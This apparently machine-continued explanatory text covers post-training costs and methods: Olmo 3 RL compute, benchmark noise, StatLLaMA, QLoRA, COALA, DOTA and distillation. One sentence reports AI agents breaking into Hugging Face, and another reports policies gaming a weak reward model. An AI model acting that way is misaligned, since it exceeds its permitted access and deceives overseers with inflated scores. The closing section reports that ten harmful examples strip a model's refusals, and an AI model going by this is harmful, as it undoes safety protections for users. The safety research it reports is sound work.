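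Reinforcement learning for the two versions took about 140,000 GPU-hours, close to the 147,000 for all of R1's post-training, although R1 is a much larger model. Most of the work was generating answers. Each update used 1,024 answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so the 2,300 updates used at least 23 billion tokens, about 90 times the maximum that InstructGPT generated. Of the 224 GPUs, 160 only generated answers, and the 64 that updated the model spent three-quarters of their time waiting for those answers.

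Better software cut the compute needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model on all the prompts once from about 24,000 GPU-hours to 6,700. The first system took 14 days on 72 GPUs, and a later version took seven days on 40. The largest gain came from sending new weights to the generating GPUs without stopping them, so an answer could begin under one version of the policy and finish under the next. Starting a new answer as soon as one finished also helped, since waiting for the longest answer in each batch could have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute.

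SFT of the 7-billion-parameter Think model is much cheaper. At the speed the team reached in pretraining, training on the 45 billion SFT tokens would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,300 at $2 per hour. Long examples slow training, so the actual cost was probably higher.

### Developing the recipe

The 56 days began when the recipe was nearly finished. The team had developed it on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one, so the $2.75 million they report for the cluster excludes most of the experiments.

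The team ran many of these experiments. For SFT, they trained separate models to measure the effect of each category of data. For DPO, they removed or enlarged one category at a time, then compared nine hand-made mixtures. Intuition was not a reliable guide, since adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code. Reinforcement learning was too expensive for them to test every dataset and algorithm. They ran 500 to 1,000 updates on single datasets, tried new algorithms mainly on mathematics, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mixture for the larger model without tuning it again.

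The RLHF Book says that a single experiment on scaling reinforcement learning can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Ten experiments at the low end would use nearly four times as much compute as Olmo 3's first reinforcement learning run. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a small share of research and development compute at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, as they do at OpenAI. Experiments also use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, since more time goes to debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs.

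In an analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI argues that the need for so much testing, especially on larger and newer models, was a central reason OpenAI did not just scale up post-training on the larger GPT-4.5. A team that copies a published recipe avoids much of this testing, but still has to search again for learning rates on its own base model.

### Evaluation and faults

Evaluation took 10–20% of the compute while the team developed the recipe on its 7-billion-parameter model. Reasoning models take a lot of compute to test because they write long answers. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the team sampled 32 answers to each and averaged the results. At 10,000 tokens per answer, testing one version of the model on one year's questions generates almost 10 million tokens. After SFT of the 32-billion-parameter model, evaluation, merging and checking took about 12 hours.

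The team chose between candidate models using both benchmarks and a "vibe test", a set of informal questions put to each candidate. For the Instruct model, they used DPO pairs with similar lengths to keep answers concise. This lowered mathematics scores, but the testers nearly always preferred the shorter answers. The concise version also scored higher after reinforcement learning, so choosing by the DPO scores alone would have produced a worse final model.

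The DPO sweep needed about 18 hours of computing but took multiple days because the cluster was unstable. Faults also took up at least one of the five days of reinforcement learning. Silent failures waste compute too. Zhang and colleagues warn that an early mistake in the rewards can affect later learning, because each update changes the answers that the model generates next.

The work also takes people. Ettinger and colleagues list 30 core contributors, although that number covers pretraining as well.

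### Noise in the benchmarks

To see how far they could trust small differences, the team evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. The table compares these averages with the effect of DPO on the 32-billion-parameter model. The third column gives the smallest difference between two single evaluations that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Difference needed | Change from DPO |
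|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | +1.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | +9.5 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | −3.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 | +4.0 |
| Omega | 0.56 | 1.5 | +2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.54 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 0.46 | 1.3 | +1.6 |
| AGIEval | 0.43 | 1.2 | +1.9 |
| BigBenchHard | 0.39 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.29 | 0.8 | +6.1 |
| MBPPPlus | 0.27 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
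| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| PopQA | 0.16 | 0.4 | +3.9 |

Nine of the 14 changes are larger than noise would explain. The gain on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is within the noise, although an equally large gain on AGIEval is not. Even the drop on IFEval is doubtful, because another table in the same paper puts it at only 1.4 points.

These figures measure only the noise from testing the same model again. Retraining it with a different random seed adds more noise. Li's five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K, larger than any figure in the table. Repetition is the only general remedy, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

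### Preference training and reinforcement learning at the frontier

The SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert presented has post-training growing from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, but it doesn't separate preference training from reinforcement learning on tasks. Olmo's figures give some idea of the split. Reinforcement learning took 72–79% of the compute in its itemised post-training runs, depending on the size of the DPO sweep, and DPO took at most 9%.

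The imbalance is probably greater at the largest companies. SemiAnalysis says the leading laboratories are intent on scaling compute for reinforcement learning, and the tasks they train on have become much longer than Olmo's. Lambert presents Microsoft AI data on a million rollouts from one day of a training run.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
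| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

For GRPO, sixteen attempts at a typical software task would take about 25 hours of running time in total, though they can run in parallel. Long attempts also need more memory for the key-value cache, and where no program can check the result, another language model must grade it. Monitoring also takes compute. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI put this overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

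Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier "is rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He thinks enough funding and commitment could solve the problem. His view draws on his experience as a core contributor to Olmo 3, where a well-equipped laboratory stopped a run for lack of compute while its scores were still rising.

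His judgement applies much better to reinforcement learning on long tasks than to preference training. One of Olmo's DPO jobs cost about $2,300 for a 32-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning for the two versions cost $280,000. The two kinds of training overlap somewhat, since a fifth of Olmo's reinforcement learning prompts were chat requests, with a model judging the quality of the answers. A team that wants its chat model to learn from answers as they change would also have to pay to generate some, but these take minutes rather than hours.

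## Small budgets: single-GPU training, distillation and skipping the stage

One DPO job for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 ran on 64 GPUs, but many university groups and small companies have between one and eight. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) describes a project on that smaller scale. Zeng and Huang, at a statistics institute in Taiwan, wanted a small model that could answer questions about statistics.

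### StatLLaMA

Zeng and Huang trained small LoRA adapters on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, keeping the model's weights frozen in a compressed 4-bit form. They used Unsloth, a library that speeds up this kind of training, for small jobs and eight A100 GPUs from a national computing centre for larger ones.

They compared three routes. The first took the base model through extra pretraining on statistics papers and definitions, then SFT, then DPO. The second added general instruction training on 115,000 examples before the SFT. The third skipped the extra pretraining and began with Llama 3.2 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For DPO, they combined 2,382 statistics pairs written by Google's Gemini with 2,393 public mathematics pairs.

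The table shows accuracy in per cent for the first and last routes. AP Statistics is a set of 287 multiple-choice questions at introductory college level, and ARC tests school science.

| Model | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.9 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| Base, extra pretraining and SFT | 33.9 | 26.1 | 43.5 |
| The same, then DPO | 27.9 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| Instruct model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
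| Instruct, then SFT | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| The same, then DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| StatLLaMA, after a short final round of SFT | 58.8 | 41.5 | 40.6 |

DPO lowered the base-model version's GSM8K score by six points but raised the Instruct version's by 4.4, recovering part of the 9.9 points lost during SFT. Zeng and Huang suggest that a model with weak instruction-following can't interpret the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. Half the preference pairs were mathematics problems, so some of the Instruct version's recovery may come from the data rather than from DPO.

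DPO raised accuracy in statistics only from 41.1% to 41.5%, which is one more correct answer out of 287. StatLLaMA answered 11 more questions correctly than the Instruct model it started from, a gain small enough to be partly chance, and it lost 5.6 points on GSM8K and 3 on ARC. Reviewers with statistical training, however, found its explanations better. In a consulting exercise, for example, it recommended a suitable test for repeated measurements and named the test's assumptions.

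Zeng and Huang also tried GRPO with three settings on another SFT version. All three lowered the GSM8K score, by 1.4 to 4.6 points, and one lowered the ARC score by five points. DPO from the same starting point lowered GSM8K by 0.7 points and left ARC almost unchanged. They conclude that DPO is the steadier method, but the two methods trained on different data, and they didn't have the budget for repeated runs or a full search for settings.

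In the final round of SFT, on questions from a statistics forum and a knowledge graph, a full pass over the data lowered the GSM8K score by 2.7 points, while 150 updates with a smaller adapter lowered it by 0.2.

Small teams also lose time to their tools. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a toolkit called AlignTune, found that Unsloth modifies a shared software library as soon as a program loads Unsloth. Two runs with identical settings can therefore train differently if one loaded Unsloth first. A team that doesn't notice this may attribute the difference to the methods it is comparing.

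### Quantised LoRA

LoRA trains few parameters, so most of its memory goes to the frozen weights, which take two bytes each. Quantised LoRA (QLoRA) cuts this to half a byte by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, typically of 64. For each block, it stores the largest magnitude once and records each weight as the nearest of 16 fixed fractions of that magnitude. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 is stored as the available fraction closest to 0.25. The GPU converts each block back to 16 bits whenever it needs the weights for a calculation. The rounding introduces small errors, but the adapter keeps its full precision and trains on top of the rounded weights, so it can partly correct for them.

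For the 7-billion-parameter model, the memory before activations is as follows.

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 14 GB | 5 GB | 19 GB |
| Quantised LoRA, rank 128 | 3.5 GB | 5 GB | 8.5 GB |
| Quantised LoRA, rank 16 | 3.5 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.1 GB |

The totals for LoRA apply to DPO as well as SFT, because the model with its adapter switched off serves as the reference model. A consumer graphics card with 24 GB can therefore run DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with most of its memory free for activations. Popular libraries support this without specialist programming.

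Quantisation reduces memory use but not computation, because each update still runs the text through all 7 billion parameters. Converting the weights adds further work. Zeng and Huang's preliminary tests suggest that Unsloth makes up for some of this by training 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the standard software, with 20–30% less memory.

### COALA: a small scoring network

COALA, the method in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026), leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It trains a small network to identify preferred answers and uses that network to steer the model as it generates text.

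COALA runs each training answer through the frozen language model and takes the model's last internal representation, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. It then trains a network with one hidden layer on these lists to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

Training such a network is normally a non-convex problem, so the result can depend on the starting point and the learning rate. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any point where it stops falling is the overall minimum. The problem is non-convex because of the hidden units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Fixing in advance which units are active for which examples makes the output linear in the weights and the problem convex. There are far too many possible activity patterns to include them all, so COALA samples some.

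COALA then freezes the hidden layer and retrains only the output weights θ, with the loss

log(1 + exp(γ − β · y · θᵀh))

Here h is the hidden layer's output, y is +1 for a chosen answer and −1 for a rejected one, and γ is a margin. This is logistic regression, a simple convex problem.

When the finished system generates text, the language model proposes a few candidates for every fifth token. The scoring network rates the text with each candidate added, and the program shifts the probabilities towards the better-rated ones. With five candidates, this adds about one pass through the language model per token on average, although the GPU can process the candidates together. Some of the computation therefore moves from training to use, where it is repeated for every answer.

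Feng and Pilanci report that COALA used 17.6% of DPO's computation on Llama 3.1 8B. Only the ratio is informative, because the total they give, 1,805 trillion operations, is enough for a model of this size to process only about 110,000 tokens, far fewer than the dataset contains. COALA ran on one 24 GB consumer card, while DPO with LoRA ran on a 40 GB A100. They did not quantise the model for DPO, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO needs the larger card.

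On a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, COALA and DPO scored about the same for Llama on tutoring conversations (40.9% and 40.7%). COALA led by 20.6% to 18.9% on UltraFeedback and by 27.6% to 21.8% on film reviews. In a human evaluation, 107 people chose among answers from four methods.

| Task | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring answers | 39.1% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 16.6% |
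| Positive film reviews | 42.7% | 24.8% | 20.1% | 12.4% |

The margins of error are about nine points, so the lead over DPO is clear for film reviews but not for tutoring.

The DPO models in these tests also look badly tuned. Mistral 7B scored 1.9 on MT-Bench after DPO on UltraFeedback, compared with 3.6 after SFT alone. Zephyr, which was also trained from Mistral 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 7.34. Feng and Pilanci averaged their scores over only 20 questions per judge, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. They list a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the methods they compare with COALA, which is 400 times Zephyr's rate for DPO. LoRA tolerates higher rates than full training, but this one may still have been too high.

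COALA is limited by what the frozen model's representations contain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scoring network classified 90% of the film reviews correctly and 71% of the tutoring answers, but only 58% of the UltraFeedback answers, where guessing would give 50%. Training is guaranteed to find the best scoring network for the given features, but that network will still classify poorly if the features are uninformative. Feng and Pilanci expect difficulties with subtle creative styles and with tasks that need a fundamentally different way of writing. For short, factual answers on a private machine, the method may be good enough.

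They also labelled the tutoring data for free, without a judge. In 26,621 synthetic conversations, they marked the tutor's immediate reply to a question as chosen and the tutor's next reply as rejected, which gave 65,606 pairs. The later reply often answers a different question, so a model learns little from these pairs beyond directness.

### DOTA: choosing questions before generating answers

A team that wants the benefits of online DPO has to generate new answers as the model changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, cut this cost by generating answers only to questions that seem likely to teach the model something. Their method is called DOTA, and it ranks preference pairs by a quantity they call preference perplexity:

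PFP = log π(y⁻|x) − log π(y⁺|x)

The score is high when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. DOTA needs almost no extra computation to get this score, because the program already computed these probabilities while generating the answers.

The argument for PFP starts from DPO's gradient, which contains a weight based on how well the policy already separates each pair relative to the reference model. DOTA resets the reference model to the current policy often enough to keep this weight close to one half for every pair, and the rest of the gradient depends only on the policy. Zhang and colleagues infer that pairs with a higher PFP produce larger updates. This is more a rule of thumb than a proof, because the size of a log-ratio doesn't determine how steeply it changes with the model's parameters.

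PFP also uses total probabilities, so it depends on answer length. In the earlier SimPO example, the PFP is −24 + 50 = 26, although the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability per token. DOTA may therefore favour pairs in which the better answer is longer, a pattern that already causes problems in preference training.

PFP requires answers, so DOTA has to guess which questions will produce useful pairs. It works as follows:

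1. The policy answers a small random sample of questions, and a reward model marks the better and worse answer to each.
2. DOTA uses these pairs to adjust an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, and groups all the questions into clusters that should yield similar pairs.
3. It picks a cluster, generates answers to a few of its questions and updates the cluster's average PFP. It repeats this until it has enough pairs.
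4. The policy trains on the pairs, becomes the new reference model, and the next round begins.

Always choosing the cluster with the highest PFP would produce many similar pairs. DOTA therefore adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely visited, a standard technique for what statisticians call bandit problems:

cluster score = average PFP + α · √(2 · ln(total visits) / (visits to this cluster + 1))

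Suppose α is 2, and DOTA has visited cluster A nine times and cluster B once. A has an average PFP of 3.0 and a bonus of 1.4, for a total of 4.4. B has an average PFP of 1.5 and a bonus of 3.0, for a total of 4.5, so DOTA visits B next.

Zhang and colleagues tested DOTA on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with 13 benchmarks. It matched the results of training on the full set of questions while using a third of the computation. Compared with the best earlier selection methods, it halved the computation and raised accuracy by 2%. Generating two answers to each of UltraFeedback's prompts costs roughly $600, so cutting that by two thirds would save a small team about $400 per round.

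Selection can also improve fixed datasets. *Less is More* (2025) reports gains of 3% to 8% on AlpacaEval 2 from training on a selected 10% of UltraFeedback. In online training, the method still has to generate every pair before discarding most of them, so it saves compute on the model updates but not on generation.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether careful selection beats picking the same number of prompts at random. Their selection method chose uncertain prompts and pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. They ran online DPO with LoRA on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection gave no consistent improvement in win rates and made each cycle about 20 times slower. They suggest that a current model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

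Selection did help one fragile model. With random pairs and one of the judges, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed, while its average did not change with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues did not test DOTA, which adds much less work per cycle, so their result does not refute it. Their result does suggest trying a random third of the questions first.

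In the same experiments, when a small, weak reward model labelled the pairs, policies could win more than 90% of comparisons judged by that model while their benchmark scores fell by over ten points.

### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning gives a model one score for a whole answer. On-policy distillation gives it feedback on every token. A small student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model reads it and assigns its own probability to each possible token at each position. The loss at position t is

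Σᵥ π(v) · log [π(v) / π_T(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, π is the student and π_T is the teacher. RLHF uses the same KL divergence to keep a policy close to its reference model, whereas distillation uses it to bring the student close to a better model, the teacher.

A common version scores only the token the student wrote, using log(π_T/π) as the advantage. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.10, the advantage is −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes it more likely. For the moon prompt, a teacher that would never open with an encyclopaedia entry would penalise the first few words of such an answer, whereas a reward model would give the whole answer a single low score that doesn't identify the words responsible.

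SFT on teacher-written answers also transfers skill, but it trains the student on text that the student might never generate itself. On-policy distillation corrects the mistakes that the student makes in its own answers. The teacher adds little to the running time because it can process a finished answer in one pass.

Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) compares the cost of reinforcement learning with that of on-policy distillation, starting both from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on answers from larger Qwen3 models.

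| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation would cost about $3,600 and take nine days on a server with eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 and take three months on the same server.

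The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, a larger model that Alibaba had already put through full post-training, including reinforcement learning. Distillation depends on that work and passes on its results. A small team can avoid that expense by downloading a teacher, if the licence allows distillation. The team also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't supply. Zeng and Huang had only Gemini's text, so they used ordinary SFT on it.

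Memory is the other constraint. A 32-billion-parameter teacher takes 64 GB in 16-bit form, or 16 GB when quantised to 4 bits. Adding a 7-billion-parameter student trained by LoRA brings the total to 83 GB or 35 GB, respectively, before activations.

### Several teachers for one student

Large developers now use the method to combine specialist models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can weaken a model's writing, and training on every domain at once forces compromises between them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi trained a separate teacher for each domain, then had one student answer prompts from all the domains, with the matching teacher scoring each answer. The training signal is the log-ratio above, plus an optional term for an ordinary reward. The student matched or beat the best teacher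 in most domains.

*P²-MOPD* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot's Kimi team among the developers that have since adopted it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, each trained with its own SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning. Since each prompt goes to only one teacher, scoring takes no more compute with twelve teachers than with one. Training the twelve is expensive, though, so a small team can't afford the full recipe unless it can download suitable specialists.

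The method also doesn't work equally well with every teacher. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that the student struggled to learn medical and tool-use skills from teachers trained by SFT, although it came close to the teacher in finance. Starting the student from merged weights helped substantially. Merging takes the difference between each specialist's parameters and those of the model they all started from, then adds a fraction of each difference to that original model. It requires no training, but the specialists must share a common ancestor, and good fractions are harder to find when there are more specialists. *P²-MOPD* adjusts the fractions during distillation, which raised recovery of the teacher's advantage in the worst domain from below 50% to nearly 90%.

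Merging alone may be worth trying for a team with one GPU. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging specialists in text and images closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. It also cites work in which merging recovered most of the gains from the multi-teacher method, and in which well-tuned SFT on the teachers' answers matched that method. On-policy distillation may therefore have a smaller advantage than Qwen3's table suggests when the alternative is tuned as much.

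### Stopping after SFT

The cheapest option is to skip the preference stage. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. In 43% of comparisons, human raters judged the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better. The paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment.

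In the RLHF Book, Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but he argues that these gains do not always carry over to harder skills. He says this is why Meta wouldn't have trained its Llama chat models on such a small dataset alone. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, after which base models write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests. He also points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute changed only its post-training.

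Lambert also believes that the base model sets most of a finished model's potential, but he disagrees about how much work it takes to bring that potential out. The earlier cases support him. Preference training improved Zephyr's chat score only modestly, but the stages after SFT multiplied Olmo 3 Instruct's score on competition mathematics by seven, which is hard to describe as a change of style. A team that needs a polite assistant for simple questions can reasonably stop after SFT and spend its money on better examples. If preference pairs are available, ORPO, which adds a small preference term to SFT, is an inexpensive compromise.

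### Adapting an aligned model

A team can also start from a model whose preference training somebody else has paid for, as StatLLaMA's best route did with Meta's Instruct model. That model scored 64% on GSM8K before Zeng and Huang trained it further, while their two routes from the base model ended at 27–28%. Careful work with 5,000 preference pairs could not make up for Meta's much larger investment. Olmo 3's published intermediate versions also let a team start after whichever stage it can't afford, without repeating the experiments behind the recipe.

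Further fine-tuning can undo part of the developer's alignment training, and safety behaviour seems especially easy to damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

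Preference training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. OLMo 3 7B became much less safe after DPO on synthetic summaries. None of the three benchmarks in Zeng and Huang's project measures refusals, so they would not have detected such a change in StatLLaMA. Testing a model this small on a few hundred unsafe requests before and after training would reveal a large drop in refusals and take less than an hour of GPU time.
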